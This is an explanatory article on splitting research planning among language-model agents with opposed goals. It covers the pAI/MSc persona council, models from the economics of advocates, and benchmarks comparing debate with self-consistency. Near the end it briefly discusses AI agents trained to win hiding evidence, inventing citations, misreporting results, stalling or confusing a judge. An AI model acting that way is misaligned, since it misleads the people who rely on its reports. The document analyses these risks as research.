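# Giving AI agents opposed goals when planning research

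## What it means to give agents opposed goals

Giving agents opposed goals means dividing the planning of a research project among several language models, or several copies of one, and giving each a goal that partly conflicts with the others' goals. For example, one agent has to make the project useful to practitioners, while another has to make the mathematics as strong as possible. No plan can do both perfectly, so the two agents are bound to disagree somewhere. The designer hopes that working through this disagreement will produce a better plan than the simplest method, which is to have one model write the research question, the case for asking it, and the list of tasks.

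In *pAI/MSc* (2026), Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio describe a system that plans this way. They built it at MIT to turn a human researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper, mainly in machine learning theory, and they aim for the human to have to step in at most ten times. Every run starts with a "persona council", in which three agents debate what the project should be. The Practical Compass pushes for timely questions that practitioners care about. Rigor & Novelty pushes for rigorous and, if possible, new mathematics. The Narrative Architect pushes for the strongest story, which includes choosing where the paper should agree with the field's folklore and where it should contradict it.

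The three agents debate in structured rounds rather than simply voting. The rules for combining their positions require each conflict to be stated openly and decided, so the final plan cannot just be a midpoint between them. Another agent then searches the literature, assuming that someone has already established the central claim. If the direction fails this screening, the run goes back to the council. If it passes, later agents turn it into concrete goals and assign the work to a theory track, an experiment track or both, which the system then launches.

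Abdelmoneum and colleagues report that when a single agent at this stage had to come up with the idea, justify it and plan it all at once, it tended to settle too quickly on plans that were generic or merely looked attractive. Quality "improved substantially" once several agents debated, and plans got better again when each agent had an explicit goal of its own. The competing goals "consistently produced better decompositions and more informative disagreements than a single planner". The researchers add that this does not solve the problem of finding good research ideas in general.

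Neither observation is backed by measurements. Abdelmoneum and colleagues give no count of runs, no scores for the plans and no account of who compared them, so these are the impressions of people who built the system and watched it work. They start from the shortcomings of debate without explicit goals but end by comparing their system with a single planner, which leaves open how much the goals improved on debate alone. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) raise a more general difficulty in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. When a group of agents does better than one, the cause may be the collaboration, but it may also be the careful role prompts or just the extra computation that several agents use.

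An ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributed, would help here. Abdelmoneum and colleagues suggest four for future work, but none for the persona council. The four cover the search over proof strategies, the strict checking of output files, the automatic repair of long runs, and the option of having several models draft the same output.

Planning is hard to measure. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems for research, calls idea generation "the least verifiable stage" of producing a research contribution. Researchers can run code to see whether it fails, but they can't tell how good an idea is until someone has done the experiments.

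### Agents, roles and objectives

In this literature, an agent is a language model working on a task with its own instructions, and often with tools and a memory. Van Duijn and colleagues divide an agent into the model and a "harness", the ordinary code that builds the prompts, calls the tools and keeps track of what has happened. A designer can therefore create three agents by running one model three times with three sets of instructions.

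A single planner is one agent that proposes, justifies and plans the whole project. A panel is a set of agents working on the same problem with different goals, like the three in the persona council. The synthesiser is the agent that turns the panel's positions into one plan. The core of any such plan is its decomposition, which divides the research problem into sub-problems and sets out their order and how they depend on one another.

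The most important distinction here is between a role and an objective. A role is the part an agent plays, such as sceptic or practitioner, and an objective, or goal, is what the agent has to bring about. "You are an experienced statistician" sets a role but leaves the agent free to agree with everybody. "Find the weakest inference in this plan, and press until the plan either drops it or tests it" sets an objective without mentioning statisticians. Van Duijn and colleagues say an assigned role consists of a persona, an objective and a protocol for interaction. By that definition, the statistician prompt has only the persona.

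The persona council is unusual because its members have different goals. The project's website, PoggioAI, describes the council as three critical reviewers who debate and refine research directions, which could also describe reviewers who share a goal. A designer who copied only that description might well leave out the difference in goals.

Writing an objective into the prompt does not guarantee that the agent will pursue it. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), agents with different personas debated and drafted constitutions, and one of them, the Hegemon, was assigned to be the adversary. In two of the six model families, the Hegemon never acted as an adversary. It agreed with the other agents from the start, so group pressure cannot have worn it down. Where it did act as an adversary, its positions appeared in the debate but not in the final text. Drafting a constitution is very different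 from planning an experiment, so these results should not carry much weight for research panels. They do suggest checking whether the agents really opposed one another and whether any of that opposition is reflected in the plan.

### What makes goals opposed

Goals are opposed when no single plan can fully meet all of them. Formally, let $u_i(p)$ be how well plan $p$ meets the goal of agent $i$. The goals are opposed if no single plan maximizes every $u_i$. The agents can still agree about many plans. Some plans may meet every goal fairly well, and others may be bad for all the agents, in which case the whole panel should reject them.

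Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that a popular trick for training neural networks works for a different reason than most people think. An agent with the practical goal would push for experiments on the large models that companies train. An agent with the theoretical goal would push for a theorem, which may be provable only for a tiny two-layer network. An agent in charge of the narrative would push for a direct test against the usual explanation, since the paper has no story without one. On a fixed budget, no plan can fully satisfy all three. A plausible compromise is to prove the result for the small network, derive a measurable quantity from the proof, and check whether that quantity behaves in a medium-sized model in a way that the theorem predicts and the usual explanation doesn't. This compromise already decomposes the research into sub-problems with a definite order.

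*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system with a similar panel. An Innovator proposes risky hypotheses that go against conventional assumptions, a Pragmatist assesses whether they are feasible with the available hardware and time, and a Contrarian looks for weaknesses and confounds. The synthesiser then reduces the discussion to two to four falsifiable hypotheses, each with test criteria and the baselines it needs. Liu and colleagues call these roles "complementary", where Abdelmoneum and colleagues speak of competing objectives, but the goals do conflict, because the boldest hypothesis will often be one the hardware cannot support. Unlike anyone in the persona council, the Contrarian has no project of its own to promote and opposes whatever the others put forward.

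Other designs go further and give agents completely opposed goals. In *DOVA* (2026), another system for automating research, an agent called Bull argues for a position and an agent called Bear argues against it over several rounds, with each seeing the other's accumulated arguments. A synthesis step then picks out, among other things, the points in favour that survived rebuttal. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a related design by Liang and colleagues, in which two agents take opposite sides and a third, which has argued for neither, acts as judge. In these contests, whatever helps one side hurts the other. That suits a question with two answers, such as whether to adopt a given method. But a research plan has many parts, and an agent whose only job is to attack a proposal has no reason to suggest a better one.

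### Arrangements that resemble a panel

Many systems that use several agents divide the work among them without giving them opposed goals. MetaGPT, one of the software-writing systems that van Duijn and colleagues cover, is organised like a software company. A product manager agent writes the requirements, an architect turns them into a design, engineers write the code and a tester checks it. The tester may send code back, but one good program would meet every agent's goal. Most of pAI/MSc works the same way. Its 23 specialised agents include one that proposes lemmas, one that writes proofs and one that proofreads, and the last two have no obvious reason to disagree about what the paper should be about.

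Another common arrangement gives several agents the same task and the same goal. The system in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) sends one question to several models, which answer independently in a single pass. An analysis step organises the claims in their answers, and a writing step produces one response. The answers may differ a great deal, but because of differences between the models, not their instructions. pAI/MSc has a similar optional mode called "counsel" (not "council"), in which three models draft the same output in isolation and critique the drafts before a fourth synthesises them.

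Debate in which models exchange answers is the method most similar to giving agents opposed goals. It is also the most likely to be confused with it, because Abdelmoneum and colleagues cite it as an earlier report of what they observed about debate. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Several copies of a model each answer a question, criticise one another's reasoning, and revise their answers over multiple rounds until they agree. This did better than a single model reasoning step by step or reflecting on its own answer on six tasks covering reasoning, factual accuracy and question answering.

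All the agents in that experiment had the same goal, which was to get the answer right. Unlike research plans, the questions also had answers that the experimenters could check. So the results of Du and colleagues are good evidence that an exchange between models can remove mistakes, but they have little bearing on whether agents with opposed goals choose better projects.

### Which disagreements are worth having

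Abdelmoneum and colleagues say that opposed goals gave them more informative disagreements, but they do not say what makes a disagreement informative. A disagreement should count as informative if resolving it could improve the plan. The amount of arguing is not enough to go by, since two agents can argue at length about something that makes no difference.

Decision theory has a way to put a number on this, the value of information, which people who model health policy use to decide what research is worth doing. In *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, the expected value of perfect information is the expected net benefit of a decision made with full knowledge, minus the expected net benefit of the best decision on current knowledge. For a choice among plans $a$, with an unknown $\theta$ and a payoff $u_a(\theta)$, that is

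$$V = E_\theta\left[\max_a u_a(\theta)\right] - \max_a E_\theta\left[u_a(\theta)\right].$$

In the first term one learns the truth and then picks a plan. In the second one has to pick first.

Suppose two agents disagree about whether plan A's central assumption holds. The probability that it holds is 0.6. Plan A yields 10 if the assumption holds and nothing if it fails, while plan B always yields 5. If one had to choose now, A would be the better choice, with an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. If one could settle the disagreement first, one would choose A if the assumption held and B if it failed, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. Settling the disagreement is therefore worth 8 − 6 = 2.

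All of that gain comes from the cases in which the answer changes the choice. The assumption holds 60% of the time, and one then picks A, as one would have without the answer. The other 40% of the time, one switches from A to B and gets 5 instead of 0, so the average gain is 0.4 × 5 = 2. If the agents instead disagree about the paper's title, settling the disagreement does not improve the choice of plan, because A is still the best plan and its expected payoff is still 6 whichever agent is right.

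By the same arithmetic, if the assumption were 95 per cent likely to hold, settling the matter would be worth only 0.25, because it would rarely lead to a switch. The value is highest, at 2.5, when the probability is one half and the two plans look equally good. If plan A yielded 5 or more even when its assumption failed, there would be no reason to switch, however strongly the agents disagreed about the assumption.

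These figures are upper limits because they assume that the question is certain to be answered correctly, which an argument between language models can't guarantee. Suppose the panel's verdict on the assumption is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the assumption holds. Following the verdict then gives an expected payoff of 7, and the exchange is worth 1 instead of 2. If the verdict is right only 60 per cent of the time, the exchange is worth nothing, because following the verdict does no better than picking A without any discussion. When a disagreement is worth settling but a debate is too unreliable to help, the plan should start with a small experiment.

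Nobody has real numbers of this kind for a research project, and Abdelmoneum and colleagues say that no single automatic score captures the value of research. The definition still works as a rough check if, for each disagreement, one asks which plan would be best if one agent were right and which if the other were. In the neural network example, the practical and theoretical agents might disagree about whether we can learn anything about large models from a result for two layers. If we can, the proof should come first and the experiments should test its predictions. If we can't, the project should probably drop the theorem and spend the money on experiments. The disagreement is worth some effort to settle because the best plan depends on the answer.

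Opposed goals also produce disagreements that don't depend on any unknown fact. The practical and theoretical agents might agree on exactly what each plan would deliver and still rank the plans differently, because one is assigned to value usefulness and the other rigour. No experiment can settle this disagreement, because it is about what the project is for. Somebody has to decide that before the calculation begins, because the payoffs of 10 and 5 have to measure value to the whole project, not success by either agent's goal.

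## Why opposed goals can bring out more than one planner does

The calculations above assumed that somebody had already found the reasons for and against each plan. Finding them takes work, and a planner that has found a good reason for plan A may gain little by looking for an equally good one for plan B. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) make this worry precise in *Advocates*, an economics paper that set out to explain why courts and governments so often leave information gathering to people who each defend one side, even though a single impartial investigator seems the obvious choice. Their explanation depends on what an employer can pay for.

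### One investigator or two advocates

*The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993), a lecture that draws on the pair's joint work, gives a simple version. A decision maker has to choose cause A, cause B or the status quo. In the neural network project, A could be a plan built around the theorem, B a plan built around experiments on large models, and the status quo the modest mixed plan that the researcher would follow without further evidence. Each cause may have a piece of evidence in its favour, such as a promising first lemma for A or a strange published result at large scale for B. Searching for evidence on one cause takes the searcher effort K and succeeds with probability x, independently of the other search. The decision maker picks a cause if evidence turns up for that cause alone, and keeps the status quo if both searches succeed or neither does.

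The important assumption is that the decision maker can make pay depend only on the decision, because evidence is hard to describe in a contract before anyone has found it. Tirole's example is a plaintiff's lawyer, whose fee depends on winning and on the size of the damages but not on the quality of the argument.

Suppose a single investigator has to search for both causes. If the investigator finds evidence for both, the two pieces cancel and the decision is the status quo, exactly as if the investigator had stayed at home. Let the investigator earn w if the decision is A or B and nothing for the status quo, since paying for the status quo would reward idleness. Searching one cause brings in $xw - K$ on average. Searching both brings in w only when exactly one search succeeds, which has probability $2x(1-x)$. The investigator will therefore search both causes rather than one only if

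$$2x(1-x)w - 2K \ge xw - K, \quad\text{that is,}\quad w \ge \frac{K}{x(1-2x)}.$$

The factor $1-2x$ arises because a success in the second search earns the investigator the wage w if the first search failed, but loses it if the first succeeded. Once x reaches one half, the second search is at least as likely to lose the wage as to earn it, so no wage is large enough to make it worthwhile. Tirole states this limit for x above one half. Paying different amounts for A and B, or paying something for the status quo, does not remove the limit.

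Now let two advocates do the searching, one for each cause, and pay each of them only if their own cause wins. The advocate for A wins when there is evidence for A and none for B. If the other advocate is searching too, that has probability $x(1-x)$, so the advocate for A will search if

$$x(1-x)w \ge K, \quad\text{that is,}\quad w \ge \frac{K}{x(1-x)}.$$

This is the wage Tirole gives. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), which extends the 1999 model, gives the same wage for the advocate who searches first. The other side's evidence may still cancel an advocate's, but the advocate's own search can never hurt them.

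With K = 1 and x = 0.25, each advocate needs a wage of 5.33 and the single investigator needs 8. Each advocate wins with probability 0.1875, so their combined pay averages 2 × 0.1875 × 5.33 = 2, which just covers the effort of their two searches. The investigator's pay averages 2 × 0.1875 × 8 = 3, which is 1 more for no additional evidence.

| Chance x of finding evidence | Wage for each advocate | Wage for one investigator of both | Expected total pay, advocates | Expected total pay, one investigator |
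|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 11.11 | 12.50 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 0.25 | 5.33 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.40 | 4.17 | 12.50 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.50 | 4.00 | none is enough | 2.00 | – |

When evidence is rare, the two searches seldom both succeed, so the two arrangements cost nearly the same. Advocates are most useful when a good case probably exists on each side.

In the algebra, the investigator commits to both searches in advance. An investigator who sees the first result before starting the second search is harder to motivate. After finding evidence for A, the investigator is about to collect w, and searching for B can only cost K and put w at risk. If the decision maker paid more for the status quo than for A, the investigator would have no reason to look for evidence for A in the first place. So for every value of x, as long as pay depends only on the decision and the evidence cannot be hidden,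 no wage will get the investigator to do both searches regardless of what the first one finds.

All of this follows from the restriction on pay. Tirole points out that if the decision maker could pay for evidence directly, K/x for each piece, one investigator would do as well as two advocates. In the example that is 4 per piece, or 2 in total on average. Opposition is a substitute here for being able to reward good evidence when one sees it. (*Partisan Advocates*, a later paper, allows pay to depend on the information provided and concludes that partisans are still cheaper to hire than impartial agents, so there may be more to say for people with a stake of their own.)

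### What partisans leave out

So far, whoever finds evidence has handed it over. If the single investigator can hide evidence, motivating both searches becomes easier, because an investigator who finds evidence for both causes can hide one piece and collect w for the other. The second search is then worth making at a wage of K/(x(1−x)), the same as an advocate's, even when x is above one half. But the decision maker sees a one-sided case whenever the investigator finds evidence for both causes, which happens one time in sixteen when x is 0.25 and more than a third of the time when x is 0.6.

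Advocates also hide evidence that hurts their case. Tirole's environment ministry, looking for reasons to curb pollution, may discover that curbing it is expensive, and it has no incentive to say so. The status quo can then survive because one side is withholding evidence against its own case while the other side has found nothing. Tirole calls this "excessive balancing".

Iossa and Palumbo (2002), in *Decision Rules and Information Provision*, calculate what is lost when two opposed parties replace one honest investigator and the total amount of searching stays the same. One side in a dispute is right, and there are two attempts to find proof, each of which succeeds with probability μ. If an honest investigator makes both attempts, the decision maker has no proof only if both fail, which has probability $(1-\mu)^2$. If each party makes one attempt, the party in the wrong suppresses whatever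 it finds, so only the other party's attempt can help, and the decision maker has no proof with probability $1-\mu$. For μ = 0.5, the probability of having no proof is a quarter with the honest investigator and a half with the two parties. Iossa and Palumbo still find partisans useful for monitoring a decision maker who may be biased, because partisans have a reason to appeal.

How much it matters that a party hides evidence depends on the decision maker. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied parties who try to influence a decision with information that the decision maker can verify. A sophisticated decision maker who knows what each party wants, and what sort of evidence there could be, may not need competition at all, because a party's silence suggests that it has no favourable evidence to show. With a naive or poorly informed decision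 maker, competition is not enough in general, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each party then wants to reveal the evidence that the other wants to hide. A synthesiser that takes every argument at face value is closer to the naive decision maker. But the parties in this model already have their information, so the result is about disclosing evidence and doesn't show that opposed parties look harder for it.

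*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser who chooses how hard to look for evidence and may then hide what turns up. The adviser and the decision maker both want an action as close as possible to the truth, but they start with different beliefs about what the truth is. A larger difference of opinion makes the adviser look harder, partly because the adviser expects the evidence to persuade the decision maker, but it also makes the adviser hide more. If the chance of finding evidence were fixed, the best adviser would be one who agrees with the decision maker, but when that chance depends on effort, some difference of opinion is better than none.

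The formula for the case in which everyone sees what the adviser finds is instructive. Let μ now be the distance between the two initial beliefs, b the adviser's bias in what they want, and ρ the weight that a new signal deserves. Payoffs fall with the square of the distance between the action and what a person wants. The adviser's gain from finding a signal is then

$$(\text{reduction in uncertainty}) + (2\rho-\rho^2)\mu^2 + 2\rho b\mu.$$

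With ρ = 0.5 and a reduction in uncertainty of 0.5, an adviser who agrees with the decision maker gains 0.5 from a signal. An adviser whose belief differs by 1 gains 1.25, and one whose belief differs by 2 gains 3.5. An adviser who has the same beliefs but wants a different outcome also gains 0.5, however strong the bias, because they don't expect the evidence to come out in their favour and so don't expect a search to persuade anyone. An adviser with a bias of 1 in one direction and a belief that differs by 1 in the other gains only 0.25.

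An assigned goal looks much more like a bias than a belief. Telling an agent to push for rigorous theory doesn't convince it that rigorous theory is the right choice here, and by this formula most of the incentive to search comes from that conviction. The difference is somewhat smaller when advisers can hide their findings. Even an adviser with only a bias then has a reason to search, because the decision maker suspects that an adviser who reports nothing is hiding unfavorable evidence. Che and Kartik also find that an adviser with a different opinion searches less when given the power to decide, because the adviser no longer has to persuade anyone.

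### When a further opponent makes the others search less

*Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) shows that experts can work less hard when they face an opponent. Each expert in the paper wants to push the decision maker's belief in some direction, must spend effort to search for evidence, and reveals only what helps them. For example, one expert could find evidence that would raise the belief to 0.8. Without that evidence, the decision maker treats the expert's silence as suspicious and settles at, say, 0.4. If there is no other expert, finding the evidence therefore raises the belief by 0.4. If there is a second expert, their reports will on average correct some of the decision maker's mistake, bringing the belief back up to perhaps 0.6 even if the first expert doesn't search. The first expert can then raise it by only 0.2 by finding the evidence.

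This effect is the same whether the second expert is an ally or an opponent. A decision maker can therefore be better off with one well-informed partisan than with several who have each done less work, even if those several are on opposite sides. This does not contradict Dewatripont and Tirole's result, because their model has different assumptions. Their decision maker can promise in advance to pay for particular outcomes, and their searchers mostly care only about that pay. Kartik, Lee and Suen's experts already care about the outcome, and nobody has designed their incentives.

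In a later paper, *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) leave out the search for evidence and study when adding a partisan makes the others disclose more. They find that it depends on whether disclosing or hiding evidence is costly. If disclosing is costly, as it is for a firm whose lawyers have to sort through documents, each partisan discloses less when there are others, and adding an opponent can leave the decision maker worse off. If hiding is costly, each discloses more, and an extra partisan always helps the decision maker. Their example of a cost of hiding is the $70 million that US regulators fined Honda in 2015 for not reporting hundreds of death and injury claims.

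Forcing everybody to reveal everything can discourage them from looking for information, as Xu and Suen (2012) explain in *Investment in Concealable Information*. Suppose a sender wants the decision maker's belief to be as high as possible, and it now stands at 0.5. A search is equally likely to move it to 0.7 or 0.3. If the sender has to reveal the result either way, the average is still 0.5, so the sender has no reason to pay for the search. Some freedom to hide bad results makes searching worthwhile, and the decision maker can end up with more information.

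The order of the searches matters as well. In a model by Beniers and colleagues, two advocates have two periods to search. If the advocate for A finds evidence in the first period, the advocate for B can at best restore the status quo. The advocate for B will then keep searching only if advocates are paid when the status quo is kept, but that payment also lets an advocate earn money by doing nothing. Suppose K = 1, evidence exists for each cause half the time, and one period of searching finds existing evidence half the time, which makes x equal to 0.25 again. By their formulas, each advocate then collects 6 on average for searches that cost 1.75.

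That leaves each of them a surplus of 4.25. Having the advocates take turns shrinks it, because the second one's pay can then depend on what the first one found. If each searches for a single period, the surplus disappears, because the second advocate earns K/x for cancelling the first one's evidence if there is any, and K/x for winning outright if there is none. But each cause then gets only half the searching. If each searches for two periods, the searching is complete, but the decision takes twice as long and each advocate keeps a surplus of 0.5. A panel of language models has no wages to save on, but the example does suggest a problem with instructing an agent only to get its own plan adopted. Once a rival has produced a strong case, that agent has nothing left to do, although the panel may need someone to attack the case most at that point.

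### Whether any of this applies to language models

A language model following a prompt earns no wage and does not get tired, and the designer pays for the computation. If the designer asks a single planner for ten literature searches in favour of the theorem and ten in favour of large-scale experiments, the planner saves no K by skipping the second ten. An instruction is not an incentive in the economists' sense, although Abdelmoneum and colleagues describe assigning "different roles and incentives" to their planning agents. The advocates model therefore applies to such a panel by analogy at most.

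Taken literally, the economics even counts against giving prompted agents opposed goals. The case for partisans depends on their searching harder. When the amount of searching is fixed, Che and Kartik recommend an adviser who agrees with the decision maker, and Iossa and Palumbo recommend an honest investigator. If a designer sets the number of searches in code, partisan agents can't search more, but they still have a reason to conceal evidence.

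The advocates model also fits a decomposition badly, because in that model evidence for A and evidence for B cancel out. A promising lemma and a strange result at large scale don't cancel, and together they are a good reason to prove the lemma and then test whether it explains the result. Finding both would help a single planner trying to write the best plan.

The analogy fits better when the instruction resembles payment by decision. A planner asked for "a clear recommendation" has been told to produce a decision, and a second body of evidence can only make that decision less clear. In Tirole's terms, the remedy is to pay by the piece, which here means telling the planner to find the strongest evidence for each option and leave the recommendation for later. A designer can try this with one agent before building a panel. If it works as well as opposed goals, the opposition was making up for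 a poor instruction.

The argument applies more directly when developers train each agent on rewards that depend on its side. Suppose reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a reward, gives an agent a reward w whenever the final plan adopts its proposal and subtracts K for each long search. The inequalities above then describe which behaviour the training will tend to strengthen. Part of the economic case no longer applies, though. Wages cost an employer money, but a developer spends no more to set a reward of 8 than one of 5.33, so the saving of 1 in the example has no value.

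A model that searches in sequence sees the first result before it begins the second search. If its rewards depend only on the decision, none will reliably train it to keep searching once it has found a case for one side. Using separate advocates avoids this problem. A single planner is also enough if the developer can grade the evidence itself, for instance by checking whether a cited paper exists and supports the claim. The argument for training opposed agents is therefore strongest when searching takes the agent effort and the outcome is easier to score than the evidence. Research planning fits these conditions only partly, because the quality of the chosen plan is also hard to score.

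Training agents to win also encourages the habits that the economists worry about, and others. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, mention incentives to confuse the judge or to stall. Nearly all the models above also assume that people can hide evidence but not forge it, whereas language models can invent a citation or misreport a result. Without some way of checking, an agent's report is what economists call cheap talk, an unverifiable message that the sender loses nothing by sending. Crawford and Sobel's classic result is that such communication improves as the two sides' preferences get closer, so opposed goals should make it worse. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) describes a benchmark that puts a language model in the sender's position in this game and tests whether it passes on less information when told to maximise its payoff than when told to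 be honest.

A designer can stop prompted agents from hiding evidence without making them search less, which is one advantage they have over human partisans. Xu and Suen objected to forced disclosure because people would stop searching, but a prompted agent does not need a private motive to search. The designer can have the software record every query and result and show the whole record to the other agents and the synthesiser.

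A prompted model may, though, have leanings of its own that persist whatever side it is given. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) gives an example in which Grok 4.6 answered a question about cancelling student debt with much the same firm "no" whether the user leaned for or against. Those users were asking for advice, so the example is not direct evidence about panels. But if a model leans towards one research plan before it is assigned a side, the agent told to argue for the other plan resembles Che and Kartik's adviser whose bias favours one option and whose belief favours the other. That adviser has the least reason to search for evidence. It is not yet known whether models respond to such a conflict by searching less.

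### A simpler explanation

Abdelmoneum and colleagues reported that single planners settled too quickly. Explaining this doesn't require a theory of incentives. A language model writes in order, and everything it writes depends on the text before it. If the first paragraph of a plan presents the project as a theoretical problem, the literature search, list of tasks and choice of experiments will probably be shaped by that framing. Three agents with different goals start with different framings. On this account, the goals need not conflict, as long as they differ enough, and the agents are separate enough, to stop one framing from taking over the plan before the agents have tried another.

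Some of the best support for this comes from another part of pAI/MSc. Abdelmoneum and colleagues experimented with how much the theory and experiment tracks should share. Unlike the persona council, these tracks do not have opposed goals, since both work towards the same paper and claims. When they shared too much context too early, they tended to adopt the same framing and each other's blind spots, and their outputs matched better but were weaker. The papers were better when both tracks received the same decomposition and exchanged information only at set points. So separation seems to have helped in this system without any opposition, although the evidence is again the builders' impression and not a measurement.

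Their other observation, that debate alone was not enough and each agent needed an explicit goal, fits both the incentive explanation and the alternative. It fits the alternative because copies of one model with the same instructions tend to start from the same framing, and giving them different goals is an easy way to prevent that.

The two explanations make different predictions about what happens after the agents write their first proposals. If opposed goals work by making agents search, the benefit should continue during the exchange, as each agent responds to a rival's case by looking for evidence it would otherwise have ignored, and should be largest when both sides have a good case to find. If they work by preventing an early commitment, most of the benefit comes before the exchange begins, and three agents that never communicate should do about as well as three that argue, provided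 that somebody reads all three plans. The second explanation is more plausible for prompted agents, because it relies on how language models produce text and does not require them to respond to rewards they never receive.

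## Deciding whether opposed agents are worth their cost

If most of a panel's benefit comes from its separate starting points, a designer may be able to get that benefit more cheaply by running one planner several times, with no communication between runs. Whether that is good enough depends on how the designer chooses among the resulting plans.

### Whether a program can score the result

Some research tasks have an automatic score. Abdelmoneum and colleagues mention AutoResearch, a system in which an agent edits one file of training code, trains a model for at most five minutes, and measures how well the model predicts new text. The agent can try about twelve edits an hour and keep the best. If one edit in five is an improvement, ten independent edits have about an 89 per cent chance ($1-0.8^{10}$) of including at least one improvement, and the score shows which one it is. Opposed goals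 would add little here because the agent can test each edit instead of arguing for it.

There is no such score for choosing and dividing a research problem. As Abdelmoneum and colleagues point out, the search is open-ended, and the importance of a result may become clear only years later. Ten plans for the neural network project may well include an excellent one, but to find it, somebody has to compare the reasons for and against each plan. A panel is one way to produce those reasons. The lack of a score strengthens the case for a panel at this stage because it weakens the alternative, but it doesn't make the panel's verdict more reliable.

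Most projects include some questions that can be checked directly and others that are open to debate. A designer can check whether an experiment fits the hardware budget, whether a lemma holds in a few numerical examples, or whether a published theorem already covers the claim. It makes sense to run these checks first, so that the agents debate only the remaining questions.

### Debate against one model sampled many times

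For questions with short answers, there is a way to combine repeated attempts without a score. One asks the same model many times and takes the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. It is the natural rival to debate, because a debate also produces many answers. With K agents and T rounds, a debate makes KT calls to the model, and from the second round on each agent also reads what the others wrote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, converts the total into an equivalent number of independent answers,

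$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r,$$

where r is the share of one answer's tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) that the model writes itself. With r = 0.5, three agents debating for three rounds use as much as 9 + 6 = 15 separate answers. It would be surprising if they did not beat a single one.

In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*), Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. With GPT-4o-mini, the methods beat an immediate answer from the same model in 34 of 45 comparisons, which fits the favourable results in earlier papers. But most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers told the single model to think step by step. No debate method significantly beat step-by-step prompting in more than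 a fifth of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Self-consistency usually did better still, including when it used a similar number of calls or tokens to debate.

In one of the five methods, designed by Liang and colleagues, two agents argue opposite sides before a judge. It did not significantly beat step-by-step reasoning in any of the 36 combinations. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 51.9 per cent on a mathematics benchmark where the single model scored 72.9. It corrected many wrong answers but also overturned many right ones, which is unsurprising because one agent must argue against the other's answer even when that answer is correct.

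In *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this design with Claude 3.5 on 448 graduate-level science questions, and accuracy rose from 44 to 54 per cent. With another model, Pixtral, accuracy on questions about images of everyday scenes fell from 70 to 62 per cent. They did not match the computing budgets, so extra computation could explain the gain, but it is unlikely to explain the loss.

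*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested how much debate adds to a simple majority vote. Five copies of a model answered each question, and the researchers compared a majority vote on these first answers with a vote after the agents had debated. The early vote takes less computation, because the debate starts from the same first answers. It was also more accurate on average across seven benchmarks, with both of the small models tested. For one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, longer debates reduced accuracy. When every agent could read every other agent's responses, average accuracy fell from 73.8 per cent after two rounds to 70.5 per cent after five.

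In a larger study, *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) used 23 small models to compare a three-round debate among three agents with nine independent answers. The two methods produced about the same amount of text and were about equally accurate, but the debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the agents kept rereading what the others had written. When the researchers varied the number of rounds in teams of different models, nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange.

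Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one agent and several kinds of team the same limit on reasoning tokens for questions that required combining several facts. The single agent clearly outperformed debate at 1,000 tokens, but the difference had almost disappeared at 10,000. The same was true of a team with assigned roles, including a sceptic. Debate was ahead at the smallest limit, 100 tokens, but no system could do much useful reasoning with so few.

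| Comparison | Debate, % correct | Single model, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, best debate against a vote of five | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| Choi and colleagues, Llama 3.1-8B, best debate against a vote of five | 69.9 | 72.4 |
| Ferreira and colleagues, 23 models, against a vote of nine | 84.4 | 84.8 |
| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Llama 3.1-8B, against a vote of sixteen | 56.7 | 58.1 |
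| Tran and Kiela, 1,000 reasoning tokens, against one agent | 38.8 | 41.8 |
| Tran and Kiela, 10,000 reasoning tokens, against one agent | 42.0 | 42.6 |

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reanalysed nine published studies. Multi-agent systems had beaten a single quick answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they no longer did better when compared with several answers combined. Against combined answers or matched budgets, the multi-agent systems were on average 4.2 percentage points behind. The gap was only 1.2 points where the original researchers had held some resource equal. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these averages do not describe the whole literature.

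The main exception among the nine is *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026), which tested 34 configurations on two reasoning benchmarks, using up to twenty times the compute of one step-by-step answer. The multi-agent methods kept improving after self-consistency had stopped, particularly on harder tasks. A research plan is a hard task on which people may be willing to use a lot of compute, so this result supports panels more than the averages do.

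Two other comparisons are consistent with the explanation that agents' separate attempts matter more than the argument that follows. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), debate scored within 0.7 points of self-consistency, which takes the most common of several independent answers, at six token limits. Both did better than one long chain of reasoning. On school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 93.7 per cent with debate and 88.9 with a single chain. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), the Ministral model scored 48.3 per cent on hard mathematics problems when agents revised their own answers in isolation, and 20.7 when they debated. Debating also used more than twice as many tokens.

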